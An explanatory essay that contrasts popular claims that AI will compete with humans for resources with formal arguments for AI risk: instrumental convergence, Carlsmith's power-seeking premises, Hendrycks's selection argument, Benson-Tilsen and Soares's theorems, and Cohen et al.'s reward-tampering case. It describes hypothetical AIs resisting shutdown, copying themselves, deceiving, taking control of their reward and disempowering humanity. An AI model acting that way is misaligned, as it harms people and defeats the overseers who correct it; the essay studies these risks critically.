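# Will AI compete with us for resources? Popular accounts of AI danger compared with the formal arguments

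## Two ways of arguing that AI could be dangerous

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will wipe out humanity or permanently take away its control over its own future. Thorstad (2026), a philosopher sceptical of the main argument for this risk, notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that some of the best-known AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have expressed serious concern about it. People share this concern for different reasons.

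A common argument is that AI will need the same resources we do, so it will fight us for them. Computers run on electricity, and data centres take up land, metal and water that people also use. On this view, if there isn't enough for everyone and AI is cleverer than humans, humans will lose. This is a resource-competition account, meaning any explanation of AI danger in which AI harms humans because both need the same scarce things.

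Researchers more often argue from power. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, so an AI with the wrong goal will seek power, and humanity may lose its own. This argument does not assume scarcity or that people and machines need the same things. But it is easy to confuse with the resource-competition account, because energy and matter are a source of power, so both involve resources.

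### Agents, goals and intelligence

The argument from power applies to agents. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes artificial agents, very roughly, as AI systems that have goals in the external world, hold beliefs about it, and do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means. For example, someone might have the final goal of seeing New York and the instrumental goal of buying a plane ticket. For a machine, "wanting" need not involve any feeling. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, requires only that a system come close enough to planning towards an objective that describing it that way predicts its behaviour. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, meets this standard, but a thermostat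 does not.

An AI is misaligned if it has goals or behaviour that its designers did not intend and would not want. Carlsmith applies the word only to behaviour that results from a fault in the system's objectives. If a trading program tries to make money but loses it by misjudging a share price, the program is incompetent but not misaligned. He compares this to the difference between an employee who gives a bad presentation and one who steals from the company. Other writers apply the word to the goals themselves. Either way, misalignment comes in degrees. Thorstad points out that even a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned.

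In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis. If it is right, nothing guarantees that a highly intelligent machine would drop a foolish or cruel goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which an agent can use for any end. His examples include counting the grains of sand on Boracay and calculating the decimals of pi forever. Even if there are moral truths that would move anyone who fully understood them, he argues, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to understand them. He allows a few marginal exceptions. For example, a highly intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

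This thesis is about which minds are possible. Bostrom treats how likely each of them is, and how hard it would be to give a machine a chosen goal, as separate questions. On the engineering question, he thinks a superintelligence that cares only about pi is probably easier to build than one that cares about human welfare.

Some critics deny that intelligence can be separated from values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". For this reason, it calls the familiar story of an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips "highly unrealistic". Bostrom could accept much of this. He expects even an alien species to have recognisable motives concerning food, injury or offspring because evolution shaped it,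 and he contrasts such creatures with artificial minds that have no such history. The objection also doesn't by itself show that AI would be safe, since the values that come with an organism's intelligence serve that organism, and other species have often been harmed as a result.

Orthogonality alone is not a reason to worry. A machine that counts sand is harmless unless counting sand gives it reasons to do things that people would object to.

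### Instrumental convergence

The claim that it would have such reasons goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), published in conference proceedings in February 2008, he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His standard example is a chess-playing robot. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a ten-minute presentation of the paper, he predicted that without very careful design such a robot would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources.

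Each prediction follows from the goal of playing chess plus an ordinary fact. A robot that is off plays no chess, so it has a reason to stay on. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble explaining this to his friends. If someone changes the robot's goal to include checkers, it will play less chess, so it has a reason to protect its current goal. Space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work) help with almost any goal, so the robot has a reason to get more of them.

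Bostrom generalized the idea into a thesis he called instrumental convergence. He wrote that some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed five: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology, and resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower may or may not resist. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, for example, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

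An agent with a modest goal may still keep acquiring resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can check the count repeatedly and acquire more equipment for further checks. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if acquiring extra resources has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it has no reason to stop.

Bostrom's strongest prediction, that a superintelligence would acquire resources without limit, applies to one that faces no serious rival and can easily expand into space. He says that when agents of similar power compete, acquiring more may not be worthwhile, and that nobody yet fully understands the strategic considerations. His paper therefore treats competition mainly as a complication, whereas resource-competition accounts depend entirely on it.

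Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom used the word "power" much. Tarsney observes that later writers used it to cover most of the items on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists, because survival, information and resources all add to an agent's ability to achieve its goals. Carlsmith uses the word for whatever is useful, in a given environment, to many agents with different aims, and suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term than "power-seeking". Power in this sense need not be power over anyone. Several researchers have since tried to prove a version of the claim mathematically.

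### From a useful means to a catastrophe

In a report written at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Carlsmith developed the idea into an argument with six premises. Each premise is conditional on the ones before it, and the whole sequence would have to happen by 2070. The labels for the premises come from Thorstad.

1. Possibility: people will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring power, that make plans, and that understand what gaining power would do for those plans.
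2. Incentives: there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so but look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Power-seeking: some deployed systems will seek power in unintended and very damaging ways, because of problems with their objectives. *This is the premise that instrumental convergence chiefly supports.*
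5. Disempowerment: this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe: that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

In 2021 Carlsmith put the probability that all six premises are true at about 5%, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. AlphaGo would not worry him, since it models only the Go board. Not every misaligned system would worry him either. He describes an AI that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power to only one of the two towns it should supply. People in the other town could come to serious harm, but the harm is limited because the system is not trying to extend its control or to stop anyone from correcting it. The harm from a nuclear meltdown is limited in a similar way because contamination does not try to spread, whereas an AI that sought power would work against the people cleaning up after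 it.

Instrumental convergence is the step in the argument that leads from the grid that fails one town to the agent that resists correction. Carlsmith argues that if a capable system plans strategically in pursuit of a bad objective, we should by default expect some of its misbehaviour to take the form of seeking power. He presents this as an empirical generalisation with possible exceptions. For example, the grid AI might plan cleverly for its favoured town but never consider plans that involve gaining power, perhaps because its training had discouraged them. Thorstad finds that the alignment-difficulty premise also relies on instrumental convergence, since alignment looks hard partly because it is difficult to find a useful goal for which power would not be valuable.

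How much support it gives depends on how strong a claim one has in mind. Bostrom's formulation runs from what would help an agent to what the agent will probably do, and the word "implying" joins the two. Thorstad takes it apart and adds a stronger claim that the argument needs, which leaves three strengths of instrumental convergence:

- power is useful for most goals;
- most agents will pursue it;
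- most agents will pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity.

Thorstad uses money as an example. It would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Most people pursue money to some degree, but few would greatly harm others to get it, and almost nobody tries to control the world. Showing that power is useful therefore does not prove the power-seeking premise, and showing that agents will pursue some power does not prove the disempowerment premise. Anyone who argues from instrumental convergence to catastrophe has to prove the strongest of the three claims.

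*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a chess robot that robs a bank to get money for chess books and tutors. Thorstad could use the money too, but he cares about other things, whereas the robot cares only about chess. Whether real AI systems would pursue what is useful to them therefore depends heavily on whether they will resemble an agent with a single goal, which the convergence thesis cannot establish.

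People also hold back from seeking power because of the effort it takes. Carlsmith remarks that most people have no reason to spend their lives trying to found a billion-dollar company, yet most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. In a later essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), he concedes that he had left instrumental convergence "too amorphous". An agent can have some incentive to seek power and still decide against it. An employee who thinks about hacking her company's payment system has to consider how much she would gain, how likely she is to succeed, what she would have to do along the way, what happens if she fails, and how good her life is if she stays honest. An AI would face the same considerations. If it could take over the world very easily and by many different routes, most of them would no longer matter, and even a slight preference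 for having the power would be enough. Without that assumption, Carlsmith says, it takes much more argument to show that an AI would pursue power just because power is useful. This concession, from the person who set out the six premises, makes the case for danger depend in large part on how easy a takeover would be.

### Hostility, indifference and rivalry

Popular talk about AI turning on humanity tends to run together three things that can come apart.

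Hostility means that the AI wants to harm people, either as a final goal or out of something like hatred. Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom relies on it. Bostrom opens his paper by warning against attributing human passions to machines. He borrows an example from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which old science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if a nonhuman creature would be attracted to the same women as the artist. One might expect resentment in a social species that evolved, but an artificial mind need not feel any.

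An AI is indifferent if harm to people doesn't count in its decisions. The chess robot is indifferent in this sense. If it believes that an engineer will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop the engineer permanently, and nothing in its goal gives "a negative weight to murder". Omohundro confuses the point by comparing the robot to a "paranoid human sociopath", which suggests malice. His argument requires only that the robot's goal gives no weight to the engineer's welfare.

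Two parties are rivals when one can get what it wants only at the other's expense. Two drivers after the last parking space are rivals, even if they bear each other no ill will. Rivals can compete for a good that both could use, such as energy or land, or for control, as when the robot and the engineer want the same switch in different positions. Bostrom mentions both kinds of rivalry in a footnote, where he writes that human beings "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." Rivals do not have to fight, either. Omohundro's list of ways an AI might take resources from others ranges from trade to murder.

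Resource-competition accounts start with rivalry over goods, and popular versions often go on to portray the AI as hostile, because "fight us for it" sounds like something an enemy does. In the argument from power, the AI starts out indifferent to us and becomes a rival as a result, sometimes over goods and sometimes over control. If the chess robot had its own power station, it would no longer need anyone else's electricity, but it would still have a reason to keep the engineer away from the switch.

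## The popular account: AI as a rival for scarce resources

People who expect AI to compete with us for resources mean different things. Some think a superintelligence would take the planet apart for raw material. Others expect it to treat us as we treat animals, or think that competition will breed aggressive machines. Still others worry about how much electricity and water data centres use. These versions rest on different premises, so an objection that defeats one may not apply to the others.

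Several of the popular accounts come from researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, makes the evolutionary argument in public talks. Michael Cohen, who has also modelled the danger mathematically, has told reporters that finite resources make competition unavoidable. Researchers who have one sentence to explain a long argument will often pick its most vivid step, and listeners may mistake that step for the whole argument.

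### Matter and energy

The most famous sentence of this kind is from a chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, where Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the AI would neither hate nor love people, but that a person is "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He was describing an AI that had already mastered molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom) and could therefore rearrange all the matter in the solar system. Such an AI would not need robot armies or blackmail, and it would kill us unless its goal gave it a reason to keep us.

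Yudkowsky later restated the point in terms of opportunity cost, in a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quotes. An opportunity cost is what someone gives up by using a thing one way rather than another. A farmer who leaves a field as meadow gives up the wheat it could have grown. An AI that wants paperclips and leaves you alive gives up the paperclips it could have made out of you.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the case at length for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument about resources runs roughly as follows:

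1. A superintelligent AI would have goals, and it would need physical equipment to pursue them.
2. It could pursue almost any such goal better with more matter and energy.
3. Human bodies, the living world and the sunlight that keeps it warm are all matter or energy that the AI could use.
4. The AI would be able to take them.
5. It would give no weight to human survival.
6. *Conclusion:* it would take them, and people would die.

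*Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, in the book's online supplement, answers an objection to the first premise. It argues that an AI that cared only about digital things would still want matter and energy to build more computers and cool their processors. People likewise have no inborn interest in what lies a hundred metres underground, yet they dig giant mines because they want things made of metal.

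Soares's blog post *But why would the AI kill us?* answers the objection that an AI would leave the Earth alone because there is so much more energy elsewhere. He replies that the AI doesn't have to choose. If it would get more energy out of the living world than it would use to collect it, it has a reason to collect that energy too. He estimates that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on a square metre, though he warns that the figure is from memory. If he is right, the gain would be small, since solar panels on the same ground would collect as much in ten days. He also argues that the AI could kill us without touching us, because the Earth would freeze if the AI surrounded the sun to capture its light.

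The book's other scenarios are similar. In two described by a review in The Listener, a New Zealand magazine, a superintelligence turns the planet's organic matter into computers, or uses the oceans as coolant until they boil dry. Only the first treats people as raw material. In the others, people die because they need the same water and sunlight as the machines, which is closer to what most people mean by competing for resources. This threat to our surroundings matters more to the argument than the more memorable line about atoms, because human bodies are a tiny part of the matter on Earth.

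Critics have attacked the premise that an AI could take all this. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, another review, lists it as the first of the book's explicit premises: a superintelligence would be capable of destroying humanity if it wanted to. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, a 2023 essay, objects that nobody has given a plausible account of how an AI could kill everyone on Earth. If believers answer that a superintelligence would invent technology we can't imagine, the essay replies that anything might then happen, including our survival. The complaint is reasonable, but it applies to any story in which AI overpowers humanity, whatever its motive, so it gives no special reason to doubt that an AI would want our resources.

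The premise that the AI would give no weight to human survival is more distinctive. Soares says that his post explains only why an AI that was completely indifferent to us would kill us, and that whether it would be indifferent is a separate question. The supplement's *Resources for Chapter 5* gives two main answers to people who hope for a better outcome: humans aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about us even slightly. *Book Review*, a mostly sympathetic summary, expands on the first answer. An AI could find better workers, trading partners and even pets than us. However, none of this matters if the AI cares about people for their own sake. Even slight concern might be enough if sparing us took very few of its resources, but researchers disagree about whether an AI would care at all.

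This version assumes that the AI is indifferent to us and that it has goals, since without goals it would have no use for matter. Whether it also assumes scarcity depends on what "scarcity" means. Economists call something scarce when people want more of it than there is, and in that sense energy is scarce for any agent that can always use more. In everyday speech, scarcity means that there isn't enough to go round. The argument doesn't require scarcity in the everyday sense, because the AI could have a thousand times the energy it needs for its current projects and still take ours.

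The second premise is instrumental convergence applied to matter and energy, so this version is much closer to the argument from power than it sounds. MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction for the public and policymakers, starts from the claim that a superintelligence would pursue goals persistently, adds that power, influence and resources help with most goals, and concludes that this puts such systems "in direct conflict with humans for resources and control". The conflict over resources is the conclusion of the argument, and someone who has heard only the line about atoms hasn't heard the reasons for it.

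Soares has a second reason, unrelated to the use of our atoms, to expect an indifferent AI to kill us. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a serious rival to the first. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to get rid of us than to watch us forever.

### Ants and gorillas

In a 2015 question-and-answer session on Reddit, a teacher asked the physicist Stephen Hawking what to tell students about AI. He replied that the real risk "isn't malice but competence", according to the transcript in the Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. As an analogy, he wrote that you probably don't step on ants out of hatred, but if you are in charge of a hydroelectric project and there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, "too bad for the ants".

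*The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, describes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's "gorilla problem": gorillas now depend entirely on humans for their survival, and humans could come to depend on the goodwill of superintelligent machines for theirs. Hinton drew a similar lesson in his 2024 Romanes Lecture at Oxford. According to Gardels, the editor-in-chief of *Noema Magazine*, Hinton said that history offers little evidence of a lesser intelligence escaping domination by a superior one.

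Put together, the comparisons suggest this argument:

1. People have power over other animals largely because people are more intelligent.
2. People often destroy animals' homes in the course of their own projects, without any ill will.
3. A superintelligent AI would be as far above us in ability as we are above those animals, and would care about us as little.
4. Its projects would sometimes require places or things that we depend on.
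5. *Conclusion:* it would probably harm us in the course of its projects.

The anthill fits this argument better than the gorilla does. The ants lose because one valley cannot hold both a reservoir and an anthill. There may be plenty of other valleys, so the conflict is over one place rather than a general shortage. The engineer is indifferent to the ants but has the goal of producing electricity. Hawking likewise describes an AI that is extremely good at accomplishing its goals.

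Gorillas would be at our mercy even if we had no use for their forest. Even conservationists who spend their lives protecting gorillas decide where the gorillas may live. The gorilla comparison is therefore about control, and it requires neither scarcity nor any particular motive in the more intelligent party. Popular writers who use the ant and gorilla comparisons together combine a story about resources with a story about power.

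People have not wiped out every animal, and cows, for example, are numerous. Soares answers that we keep cows because we don't yet know how to turn their matter into something more useful to us, and that their numbers may fall sharply once laboratories can grow meat. The horse population dropped after the car arrived, and he says the remaining horses exist because some people enjoy having them around. Boudry and Friederich note that humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total mass of mammals. Cows have become numerous by being useful to a more intelligent species, but few people would want to live as cows do.

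A more serious problem with the comparison is that ants did not design the engineer. People choose what to train an AI to do, and they can test it before they release it. Hawking allowed for this, since he said that we would be in trouble if the AI's goals "aren't aligned with ours". But the argument then depends mostly on the third premise, which the comparison doesn't support, because how people feel about ants is not evidence of how an AI would treat the people who trained it. Supporting that premise requires an argument about how hard it is to give an AI the right goals.

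The anthill analogy may also understate the danger. Ants have nothing an engineer wants except the ground they live on, and they can't stop the dam. People control the power stations and chip factories that an AI would need, and they might try to switch it off. So even if an AI cared slightly more about us than the engineer does about ants, it would have much more reason to act against us.

### Selection for aggression

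Predictions that machines will evolve to dominate us are nearly as old as the theory of evolution. Boudry and Friederich quote the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". Hinton gave a modern version in a 2024 lecture. In Gardels's summary, competing superintelligences will go through survival of the fittest. Whichever system grabs the most resources will become the smartest, and the competition will reward the most aggressive.

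Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, developed the idea in detail in 2023. He started from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin had set out for natural selection. The members of a population must differ (variation), later members must resemble the earlier ones they come from (inheritance), and some kinds must spread more than others (differential success). Nothing in these conditions mentions genes or living things. Hendrycks's argument can be put like this:

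1. AI systems differ from one another.
2. New systems resemble older ones, because developers copy, modify and imitate what already works.
3. Some systems spread more than others.
4. Where these three conditions hold, the traits that help a system to spread become more common.
5. Among competing AI systems, traits such as deception, the pursuit of power and a weak respect for rules will help a system to spread.
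6. *Conclusion:* the most influential AI systems will come to have these traits, even if nobody wants them to.

Imagine two kinds of business AI. One follows the rule "don't break the law", and the other follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law", which is Hendrycks's example of a weaker constraint. The second kind has more options, so suppose it earns its owners slightly more and companies therefore make 10% more copies of it than of the first kind in each generation. If the two kinds start out equally common, the second will make up about 72% of the population after ten generations and more than 99% after fifty, even though no company intended this and no AI tried to spread.

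This is the only version of the account involving machines that can begin without the machines having any goals. Hendrycks uses the word "selfish" for behaviour that helps a system to spread at others' expense, whatever the system intends. He compares it to the behaviour of male lions, which often kill cubs fathered by other males. Lions that do this leave more offspring, even though they don't understand genetics. This version doesn't strictly require scarcity, either. In the example of the business AIs, both kinds could keep growing in number, and the lawbreakers would still become the great majority. If computing power were limited, the lawbreakers would also crowd out the honest AIs.

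Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions but deny that the conclusion follows. Dog breeding also satisfies them, since dogs differ, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet breeders have produced many gentle and obedient dogs, because people decide which dogs breed and often kill the ones that bite. The arithmetic about business AIs works equally well in reverse. If customers preferred honest AIs and companies made 10% more copies of them, the honest AIs would take over.

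They argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. His premises are true of selection in a broad sense, which includes breeding, but his conclusion draws on what usually happens when selection is blind, meaning that no intelligent agent is choosing. So far, AI systems are more like domestic animals. People at OpenAI decided what to build and release as GPT-5; it did not come from competition among slightly different copies that GPT-4 made of itself. Developers also borrow ideas from many systems and sometimes redesign from scratch, whereas evolution mostly works through small changes that parents pass on to their offspring.

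Hendrycks could answer that market competition leaves developers little choice, because a company that refuses to build ruthless AI may lose to one that builds it. Boudry and Friederich reply by pointing to the history of aviation, where competing companies made flying much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punished them for crashes. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of the security failures that the Lockerbie bombing exposed.

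That reply works only if people can tell which products are dangerous. Everyone notices a plane crash, but an AI that only appears useful, or that breaks rules undetected, may sell just as well as an honest one. Boudry and Friederich concede that modern AI systems are opaque even to their makers, but point out that farmers bred crops for thousands of years without understanding heredity. They also mention that this sometimes went wrong, and that potato varieties often turned out to be poisonous. Farmers could at least learn from that mistake, because the poison made people ill. The dispute therefore depends less on whether AI development counts as evolution than on whether buyers and developers can detect the traits they would want to breed out.

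An AI that understood what its developers were looking for might also hide those traits. Boudry and Friederich answer that it would have no reason to hide them unless it already had selfish motives, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This seems right as a point about evolution. But an AI might get such motives in another way, for example because staying in operation was useful for its goals, and Boudry and Friederich explicitly leave instrumental convergence out of their discussion.

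Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks about one case. Domestic animals that escape human control and choose their own mates go feral, and AI systems could do something similar if they began copying themselves without supervision. If those copies varied and competed for computing time and money, blind selection could produce machines that fought to stay in operation. Boudry and Friederich consider this a grave danger. This case is also the closest to Hinton's 2024 argument, in which the AIs themselves grab resources.

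Hinton has since put more emphasis on companies. In August 2025, he proposed that they give AI "maternal instincts" so that it would want to protect people (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*). At a conference in New York in May 2026, he said that competition between bands of chimps had made our ancestors loyal to their own group and "extremely nasty to the other tribe". He expects that companies racing to build the smartest AI will likewise produce beings that are not nice to us. He thinks we can still make AI that cares about people, but that hardly anybody is trying.

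The comparison with chimps is weaker than his earlier argument. Bands of chimps competed by fighting, so being good at fighting was an advantage. AI companies mostly compete by selling things to customers, who have little reason to pay for a chatbot that is nasty to them. The race could easily make companies careless. Lichtenberg quotes Hinton saying that a person who wanted to reach a trillion dollars quickly would "just build a huge computer and get on with it". That is a good reason to worry about safety testing, but it doesn't show that competition favours aggression.

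The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised a different objection to the same talk. He said that language models are "interactive fiction" that predicts what beings would say, not beings themselves. Even if he is right, the evolutionary argument still holds, because selection can act on things that have no experience, such as viruses.

Some people expect this competition but don't think humans should mind losing it. *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, in the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes a press account of an exchange between Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk. In that account, Page said that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that the machines would then destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist".

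### Electricity and water

In the disputes over data centres in 2026, people and companies are already competing for resources that AI uses. This version of the account does not require a superintelligence:

1. Data centres need electricity and land, and many of them need water for cooling.
2. Households and other businesses rely on the same local supplies, which can take years to expand.
3. Companies expect to earn so much from AI that they can afford to pay more for these supplies than many households can.
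4. *Conclusion:* as companies build more data centres, other people will have to pay more or make do with less.

Of the four versions, this one depends most on scarcity. If the supply of power and water could grow as fast as demand, or if every data centre had its own power station and cooled itself without using local water, there would be little competition. It also involves no motive on the AI's part. The companies want profits, and their servers would use just as much electricity if they were storing photos. People do not fear aluminium smelters, which compete with households for power in the same way.

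Companies use electricity to run AI. An AI could itself fight us for electricity only if it had goals of its own, and a shortage of power is no evidence that such an AI exists. Disputes with companies have familiar remedies. A regulator can make data centres pay for new power lines, and a local council can refuse permission to build. These remedies might not work against a superintelligence, but the danger would then come from its abilities and goals, and its use of electricity would matter little.

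Competition between people could still do serious harm even if AI's goals played no part in it. Hinton said in September 2025 that rich people would use AI to replace workers, and added, "That's not AI's fault." If he is right, and governments do nothing about it, many households could lose the wages they use to pay for electricity just as data centres push up its price. They would be in much the same position as horses, which were replaced by cars even though nobody had anything against them.

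## Formal models in which resources are scarce

Researchers have built several formal models in which an AI takes resources or options away from people. To do so, they must specify how capable the AI would have to be and how little it would have to care about us. Popular accounts of competition with AI usually leave these assumptions unstated.

### Regions and resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns Omohundro's argument about resources into a mathematical model. The model is a universe divided into separate regions, one of which contains people. At each step, an agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. Some actions use up resources and others produce more. Some are possible only if the agent already has the right resources, which can include technology as well as energy and matter. The agent scores each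 region by its final state and always chooses the strategy that leads to the highest possible total score.

An agent is indifferent to a region if it gives every state of that region the same score. A "cheap lunch" is a course of action in a region that returns everything the agent put in and also produces something extra. For example, solar panels take energy to build but later collect more than they cost. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three theorems, which say roughly this:

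1. If an agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there would not interfere with its best plan elsewhere, then at least one of its best strategies takes resources from the region.
2. If those resources would also let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, then *every* best strategy takes resources from the region.
3. The same is true of an agent that cares about the region, provided that it would gain more elsewhere than it could possibly lose there.

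The proof of the second theorem is short. Taking the region's resources lets the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than any it could achieve without them. Taking them also doesn't lower the agent's score in the region, since it scores all the region's states alike. So a strategy that takes nothing from the region cannot be the best.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world made of bits. Each bit is a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but may care about some regions more than others.

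Suppose there are two regions of four bits each. People live in one and want it to read 1010. The other is a factory that reads 0000. The agent starts with no energy and gets one point for every 1 in the factory. If it leaves the people alone, it has to burn part of the factory for energy, so it can earn at most 2 points, by burning two bits and turning the other two into 1s. If it burns all four of the people's bits, it can turn the whole factory into 1s and earn 4 points. An agent that is indifferent to the people will therefore burn all of their bits.

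An agent that also gets points for 1s in the people's region will behave differently, depending on how many points it gets:

| Points for each 1 in the people's region | What the agent does | How the people's region ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.5 | Burns all of it for the factory | XXXX |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Keeps the 1s and burns the 0s | 1X1X |
| More than 1 | Burns most of the factory to turn the people's 0s into 1s | 1111 |

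The people's pattern, 1010, survives only if the agent values the pattern itself. Even an agent that cares more about the people's region than about its factory spoils the pattern, because it wants 1s there instead of 1010. By the third theorem, the agent will leave the people alone if it gives their pattern more than 2 points, because burning their region raises the factory's score from 2 points to 4.

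The theorems rest on strong assumptions:

- The agent finds the best possible strategy, which requires it to know the consequences of everything it might do.
- Having more resources never does it any harm.
- What it does in one region affects the others only through its resources.
- It has some use for the extra resources. If the factory already read 1111, the agent would have no reason to burn anything.
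- It can predict what any other agents will do, so the model can treat them as part of the scenery.
- It stands outside the universe, so nobody can switch it off unless the modeller adds a special rule.

The assumption about other agents matters most for the popular account, because the people in this model don't fight back. If they could make an attack use more resources than it gained, their region would no longer be a cheap lunch and the theorems would not apply. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept something like this when they discuss trade. In the model, the agent trades with people only while it gains more from trade than from force, whereas some writers had argued that intelligent machines would cooperate with us because cooperation is useful for most goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it reasonable to expect trade as long as the machine is not much more powerful than all of humanity.

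Soares's later point that plentiful energy elsewhere would not protect the Earth also follows from the model. An indifferent agent that has a use for more resources leaves a region alone only if stripping it would consume more than it yielded.

Thorstad (2024), the sceptic of the previous sections, is not impressed. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, he says we already knew that an agent which cares nothing for humanity would treat us badly, and compares this to his own treatment of coffee beans, whose welfare matters little to him and which he grinds every morning. Benson-Tilsen and Soares would partly agree, since they say that anyone who finds Omohundro's argument obvious will find their theorems trivial. But a blogger who worked through the proofs in *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’* was surprised that anybody had proved the claim even in a toy model,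 and became slightly more worried about AI as a result.

Thorstad's more important objection is that designers choose how much the agent cares about each region. They would naturally give the human region a high weight, and the agent would then move resources towards people. In the example above, it does so once each 1 in the people's region earns more than a point, but it still destroys what the people valued. A high weight helps only if the agent also has roughly the right idea of what is good for people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect the agent to lack this, because human preferences are complicated, but Thorstad correctly replies that they don't prove it.

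The model therefore strongly supports one part of the popular account, that an AI will take what we have if it is indifferent to us, has a use for what we have and can take it using few of its own resources. But the theorems don't establish how many goals are indifferent to people, or how likely anyone is to build an AI with such a goal.

### Taking control of the reward

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne tried to show how an AI could end up with such a goal even if its designers rewarded it for the right things. Their paper, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (AI Magazine, 2022), concerns reinforcement learning, a training method in which software receives a number called a reward and learns to act in whatever way brings the most reward over time.

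Cohen and Hutter explained the idea to general readers in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation. Their example is a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to show how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The designers hope that the agent will improve the world to raise the number.

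But the agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well. Its reward might follow the number on the box or the number the camera reads, and so far these have always been the same. The agent can find out which is right by writing a 1 on paper and holding it in front of the camera. It then gets a reward of 1, whatever number the box shows. From then on it tries to control what the camera reads, and the state of the world matters to it only as a means to that.

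Cohen went through the six assumptions behind this argument in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In order, they are roughly as follows:

1. An advanced agent can think up hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as people can. It will therefore think of the camera hypothesis.
2. It understands what it could gain and lose by learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
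3. It does not start out with a strong bias towards the hypothesis its designers would like it to hold.
4. Testing the two hypotheses costs it little, whichever of them is true.
5. If nobody could conceivably prove that something is impossible, an agent with enough different actions available can probably do it. This includes taking lasting control of its own reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any contest that it is possible to win. We would therefore be unable to stop it.

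An agent might run the test even if it thought the camera hypothesis unlikely. Suppose that it receives a reward of 0.6 at each step by improving the world, that it would have to give up one step's reward to run the test, and that it gives the camera hypothesis a probability of only 1%. If the hypothesis is true, it could receive 1 at every later step, which is 0.4 more. Over a million steps that comes to 400,000, and 1% of 400,000 is 4,000, far more than the 0.6 it gives up. If the agent looked only ten steps ahead, it would expect to gain just 0.04 and wouldn't run the test.

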